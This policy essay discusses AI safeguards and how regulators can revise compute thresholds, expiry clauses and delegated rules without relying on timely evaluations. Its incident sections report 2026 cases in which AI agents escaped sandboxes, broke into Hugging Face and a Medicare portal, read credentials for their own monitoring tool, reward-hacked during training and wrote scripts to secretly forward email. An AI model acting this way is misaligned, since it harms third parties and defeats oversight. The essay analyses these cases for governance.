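Most default safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The table shows what happens to these safeguards when the developer publishes the weights, and when it never releases the model.

| Safeguard | After the weights are public | If only the developer uses the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight security | Useless | Works |
| Identity checks and classifiers | Users can remove them | Can limit which staff have access |
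| Filtered training data | Largely remains, but users can add material | Works |
| Limits on tools and internet access | Users can remove them | Work if the sandbox holds |
| Logging | The developer sees nothing | Works if someone acts on the logs |
| Staged release | Over | Does not apply |
| DNA screening and software repair | Still work | Still work |

A law that required all these safeguards at all times would therefore ban open-weight models in the class it covers. That would be a large loss, since researchers can study and adapt such models freely, and their users don't depend on one company. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions an open letter on the importance of open-weight models. A more moderate law would require filtered training data and a period of hosted access before the weights are published, and rely on protections outside the model after that. It would accept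 some risk, because a user with enough data and skill can undo the filtering.

Small developers object that they can't afford a hundred security controls. Cloud companies could supply many of these to all their customers at a lower cost. Legislators could also exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework, for example, exempts any developer whose models are not very large, as well as any whose annual AI revenue is $500 million or less and whose AI research budget is no higher than $1 billion. But such an exemption would miss small models that are dangerous. It would be better to exempt small developers from expensive duties such as level 3 security but still require them to filter out dangerous biological data, which takes little effort for a team that doesn't need that data.

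### The four test cases

The large harmless model gets safeguards it doesn't need. Weight security would cost its developer the most, though a company this size probably wants to protect its investment anyway. A biology classifier would use extra computing power and might block the translation of a medical paper. If the developer can show that the model has no tools and was trained on filtered data, it should be allowed to drop the safeguards that these facts make unnecessary.

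If the safeguards apply only to models above a certain size, they won't cover a small dangerous model. A rule for everyone who trains on dangerous biological data would cover the team, but the team built its model to use that data and would need permission to keep the data. If the team ignores the rule, DNA screening may still stop someone from making the pathogen. None of the designs that regulate chips or companies includes this backup.

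Default safeguards work better for the model that was made stronger after release. If its developer hosts it, the logs and cyber classifiers were already in place when the scaffold was published, and they may catch the new attacks without any change in the model's legal status. They may also miss these attacks, because the developer trained the classifiers on older methods. If the weights are public, the main defence is to fix vulnerable software before attackers exploit it.

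The useful default safeguards for a model used only by its developer are a sandbox, monitoring, limits on staff access and a tested off switch. These apply from the first day of training, when no evaluation could be ready. They depend on the developer obeying the law when nobody can see whether it does, and a model that can act in ways its developer cannot stop may also evade the monitoring.

### Matching the burden to the evidence

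A safeguard required of every advanced model will often apply to harmless ones, so its burden has to be small enough to justify that. Logging, sandboxes, tested off switches and security against criminals meet this standard fairly easily. Developers have their own reasons to want most of them, and applying them to a harmless model costs money but rarely stops anyone from using it. Classifiers are proportionate if they cover a narrow range of information and people can appeal when they are blocked. Security against state hackers is harder to justify for every advanced model, and could reasonably be required only of the few companies those hackers are most likely to target.

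DNA screening and software repair also burden laboratories and hospitals that have nothing to do with AI, which must wait for orders or install updates. They have good reason to accept this, because the same measures protect them from attackers who don't use AI. The new American policy is harder to defend as fair, because a university with federal funding must buy from a certified supplier, while a privately funded laboratory can order the same sequence from a company that doesn't screen.

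## Revising the rules without waiting for evaluations

Legislators can adopt a rule without a risk evaluation, but they will eventually have to ask whether it is too strict or too weak, which depends on the risk. Suppose a law requires strong security for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. After three years, legislators will want to know whether models above the threshold still need this protection and whether dangerous models have appeared below it.

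Late evaluations can help regulators set next year's threshold, but only if newer models resemble the ones tested. Regulators therefore also need ways to revise a rule that don't depend on reliable tests of danger.

| Method | What starts a revision | What it requires | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic index | A date and a formula | An estimate of technical progress | The threshold moves anyway |
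| Expiry date | A date | A vote in the legislature | The rule ends |
| Delegated revision | A regulator's decision | A regulator with staff and authority | The rule stays the same |
| Revision after incidents | Harm or a near miss | Someone who notices and reports it | The rule stays the same |

### One threshold, two aims

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold meant to keep catching that ability has to fall with it:

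threshold after *t* years = starting threshold / *g*^*t*

If *g* is 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to fall to 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, after two years.

But legislators may also want the threshold to apply only to the leading developers. It would then have to rise, because the largest training runs keep growing. If they grow 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's central scenario, a threshold of 10^25 would have to reach about 2.1 × 10^26 after two years to stay equally close to the frontier. The two versions of the threshold would by then differ by a factor of about 190.

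A model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of those two years can do what would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A rule about dangerous abilities should therefore cover it, but a rule meant only for leading developers would exempt it.

A law needs separate thresholds for guarding against known dangers and for revealing new abilities, because no single number can serve both aims. A falling threshold suits precautions against known dangers, such as help with making pathogens, while a rising one suits duties meant to reveal new abilities, such as giving government testers early access. The falling threshold will cover more small developers every year, so its duties have to be cheap to comply with.

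### How fast the threshold should fall

Nobody knows the right value of *g*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range from 3 to 60. The top figure matches the estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which depends partly on weights that its author chose subjectively. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys studies whose error bars run from about 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

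The table applies some of these rates to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The last column shows how many Nvidia A100 chips it would take to reach the new threshold in a week at full speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after two years | A100 chips needed to reach it in a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | about 13,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 5,800 |
| 10 times | 10^23 | about 530 |
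| 50 times | 4 × 10^21 | about 21 |

At the second rate, the rule would still affect mainly well-funded developers. At the last, it would cover many university laboratories.

The estimates are poor because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. The studies also miss some of the gains from reasoning training. Progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Epoch AI summarises, reports experiments in which a modern model design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny by today's standards, so the pattern may not hold for large models. If it does, an index with a single rate will be wrong for most of the models it covers.

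An index also requires some evaluation. To measure *g*, researchers have to test whether a new model is as capable as an older one. But the tests can be ordinary benchmarks in mathematics or programming, and it doesn't matter much if the results arrive a few months late.

Lowering the threshold can't work forever. Barnett points out that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He proposes restricting some AI research as well, which is far more intrusive than a threshold and would be hard to verify.

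Hardware progress calls for a different adjustment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes better algorithms from cheaper computing. Cheaper chips don't change how many operations a given ability takes, so they are no reason to lower a threshold in FLOP. But they let smaller companies reach the threshold, so a legislature that wants to spare those companies might raise it. If a limit is based on the number of chips, it has to be lowered whenever chips get faster. The American remote-access rule avoids this because its limit is based on processing performance instead.

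### Measuring prediction instead of compute

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits that use perplexity along with other measurements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the probability is always 1/2.

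Perplexity has an advantage over compute as an index because the score improves when a better method produces a model that predicts text more accurately, without anyone having to estimate *g*. Developers can also calculate perplexity quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later OpenAI models, as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged.

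In the same article, Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. A shared test text would help with comparison, but developers could then train on similar text. Perplexity is also a weak indicator of what a model can do with a new scaffold, so it would have to be used with those other measurements.

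Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached an agreed milestone. Evaluation results would still determine when to relax the rule, but a late result would delay the next model instead of allowing it to go ahead unevaluated. This is a sound way to deal with a permanent lag in evaluation if someone enforces the limits. So far the limits are voluntary, and Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

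### Rules that expire

An expiry clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This forces legislators to reconsider a crude rule even if no regulator wants to admit that it was a mistake. The length of the term matters a great deal. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an unchanged compute threshold will be 9 times too high to catch that ability after two years and 243 times too high after five.

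*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies review their controls, along with any incidents and near misses, every three or six months. The paper gives no evidence that this works better than slower reviews. Agencies could plausibly keep to that schedule for technical guidance, but a legislature that voted on AI law four times a year would have little time for other work.

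Expiry also favors whoever benefits from inaction. If a legislature is deadlocked, the rule disappears, even if most members think it is useful. That risk is reasonable for a ban on releasing certain models, which legislators should have to keep defending. It makes little sense for rules on logging or weight security, which do little harm if they last too long. Those rules could continue until someone repeals them, with a compulsory review that can't end them by default. A harsh default doesn't guarantee punctual decisions either, as Congress's "hammer" for late air pollution standards shows.

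### Letting a regulator revise the rule

A legislature can instead let a regulator change the details. In the EU, the Commission does this through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. The Commission has been slow to revisit the AI Act's compute threshold, which Bertuzzi describes as an early test of whether the Act can adapt while remaining predictable for companies.

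The Act sets no date for updating the threshold. The EU's July amendments do set a deadline for another delegated task. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where some AI products can follow existing safety law instead of parts of the AI Act, as Mondaq explains. A similar deadline for the threshold would at least force the Commission to publish a decision, even if it decided to change nothing.

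Delegation can also make an index safer. A legislature could require the threshold to fall every year by a factor of between 2 and 5, and let the regulator choose the factor from the latest evidence. A change outside that range would need a vote in the legislature. The range would limit the damage from a bad estimate and keep the largest decisions with elected representatives, though it wouldn't improve the estimates themselves.

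### What changed after the intrusions of 2026

Regulators can also learn from incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after.

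Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the open internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided not to stop the test, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. A rule requiring a pause whenever an isolated model reached the internet would have applied in May, and it would not have needed a danger threshold.

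OpenAI also learned from the investigation that, during training, an agent had exploited a flaw to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. Sabin reports that rewards like this may have reinforced the behaviour behind the intrusion.

OpenAI changed its practice within weeks. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) confirms that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. OpenAI made these decisions itself, and has since cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common standards.

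Anthropic also checked its own record and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. At the end of August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Hugging Face incident prompted a similar admission from Meta as well, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Large American banks, which had not been attacked, began to restrict what their own agents could access and how long they could run (Head Topics' *U.S. Banks Tighten AI Agent Security Following OpenAI Outages*).

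The process was slower in Australia. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August but did not email the government until 10 September. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, 92 days after the breach. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

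On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted every recommendation of a rapid review, including compulsory incident reporting and a new AI regulator. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, and had acknowledged that notification was voluntary. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027 and, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a company that fears punishment has a reason not to report.

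In the United States, the main official response has been to investigate. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from management's decisions. This affects what investigators learn as well as whom they blame. If they look only at the model, they may recommend better training without asking why the company's staff let the test continue in June.

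Congress may act too. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, notes that OpenAI supports mandatory independent verification under the proposed FRONTIER Act. But the incoming Democratic Congress may clash with President Trump, who opposes broad restrictions, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

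### Harms that leave no lesson in time

These incidents were useful because people noticed them and nobody died. Booth (2026) observes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A rule that requires an incident before anyone acts fails when the first clear sign of a danger is a catastrophe.

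Some harms are also hard to detect. If a spy copies a model's weights without leaving a trace, or a criminal gets help with a pathogen from a model that keeps no logs, investigators may never learn that AI was involved. More capable agents may be better at hiding. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the tool meant to monitor them.

A quiet period is weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years have about a 90% chance of passing without one. A regulator can reasonably tighten a rule after one serious incident, but shouldn't relax it just because nothing has happened. Relaxing it requires evidence that the models are safe or that the safeguard it mandates is useless, and evaluations, even late ones, are often the best available source.

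Near misses help in revising the rules, as long as companies report them. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* dates the event to a few weeks earlier. Such reports add to what accidents reveal, but they mostly cover dangers that the company already monitors.

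The 2026 incidents also concerned hacking, where a break-in leaves records on someone's computer. They are a good reason to strengthen sandboxes and require prompt notification, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a biology threshold is too high.

### Changing rules without losing trust

Revision can make a crude rule easier to accept. A company wrongly covered by a threshold has more reason to comply if it knows the regulator will reconsider the number next year, publish its reasons and answer objections. The company should also be able to challenge the facts behind a change, such as the estimate of *g*. The public needs the same opportunity, because a threshold that is too high leaves people exposed to models they know nothing about.

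But every revision is also an opportunity for lobbying. The EU's July amendments postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that legislators fast-tracked the change because industry and governments worried that companies and regulators were not ready. A delay was defensible if regulators weren't ready, but it was unfair to companies that had spent money to meet the original date. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gave itself more time.

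Frequent changes create problems even without lobbying. Training a large model takes months, so a threshold that fell every quarter could start to cover a run that was exempt when it began. The law could apply the threshold in force when training started, with an exception for urgent dangers. Regulators could also announce each change a year ahead, though that is a long delay if algorithms improve tenfold in that time.

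Limits that developers set together, as OpenAI proposes, would be quicker to revise than a law. But they would let a few companies decide how much risk everyone else should face, and the leading companies might prefer limits that slow their rivals. A public body should at least approve the limits and hear from people outside the industry.

Emergency rules need the most care, since legislators write them quickly and officials get used to having them. Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. It set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The expiry date forced a vote, but a vote doesn't show whether a power worked. A legislature that adopts emergency AI rules could require the regulator to publish what each rule prevented, what burdens it imposed and what evaluators have since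 learned about the models it covers. If the regulator failed to publish this before the vote, the rule would lapse.
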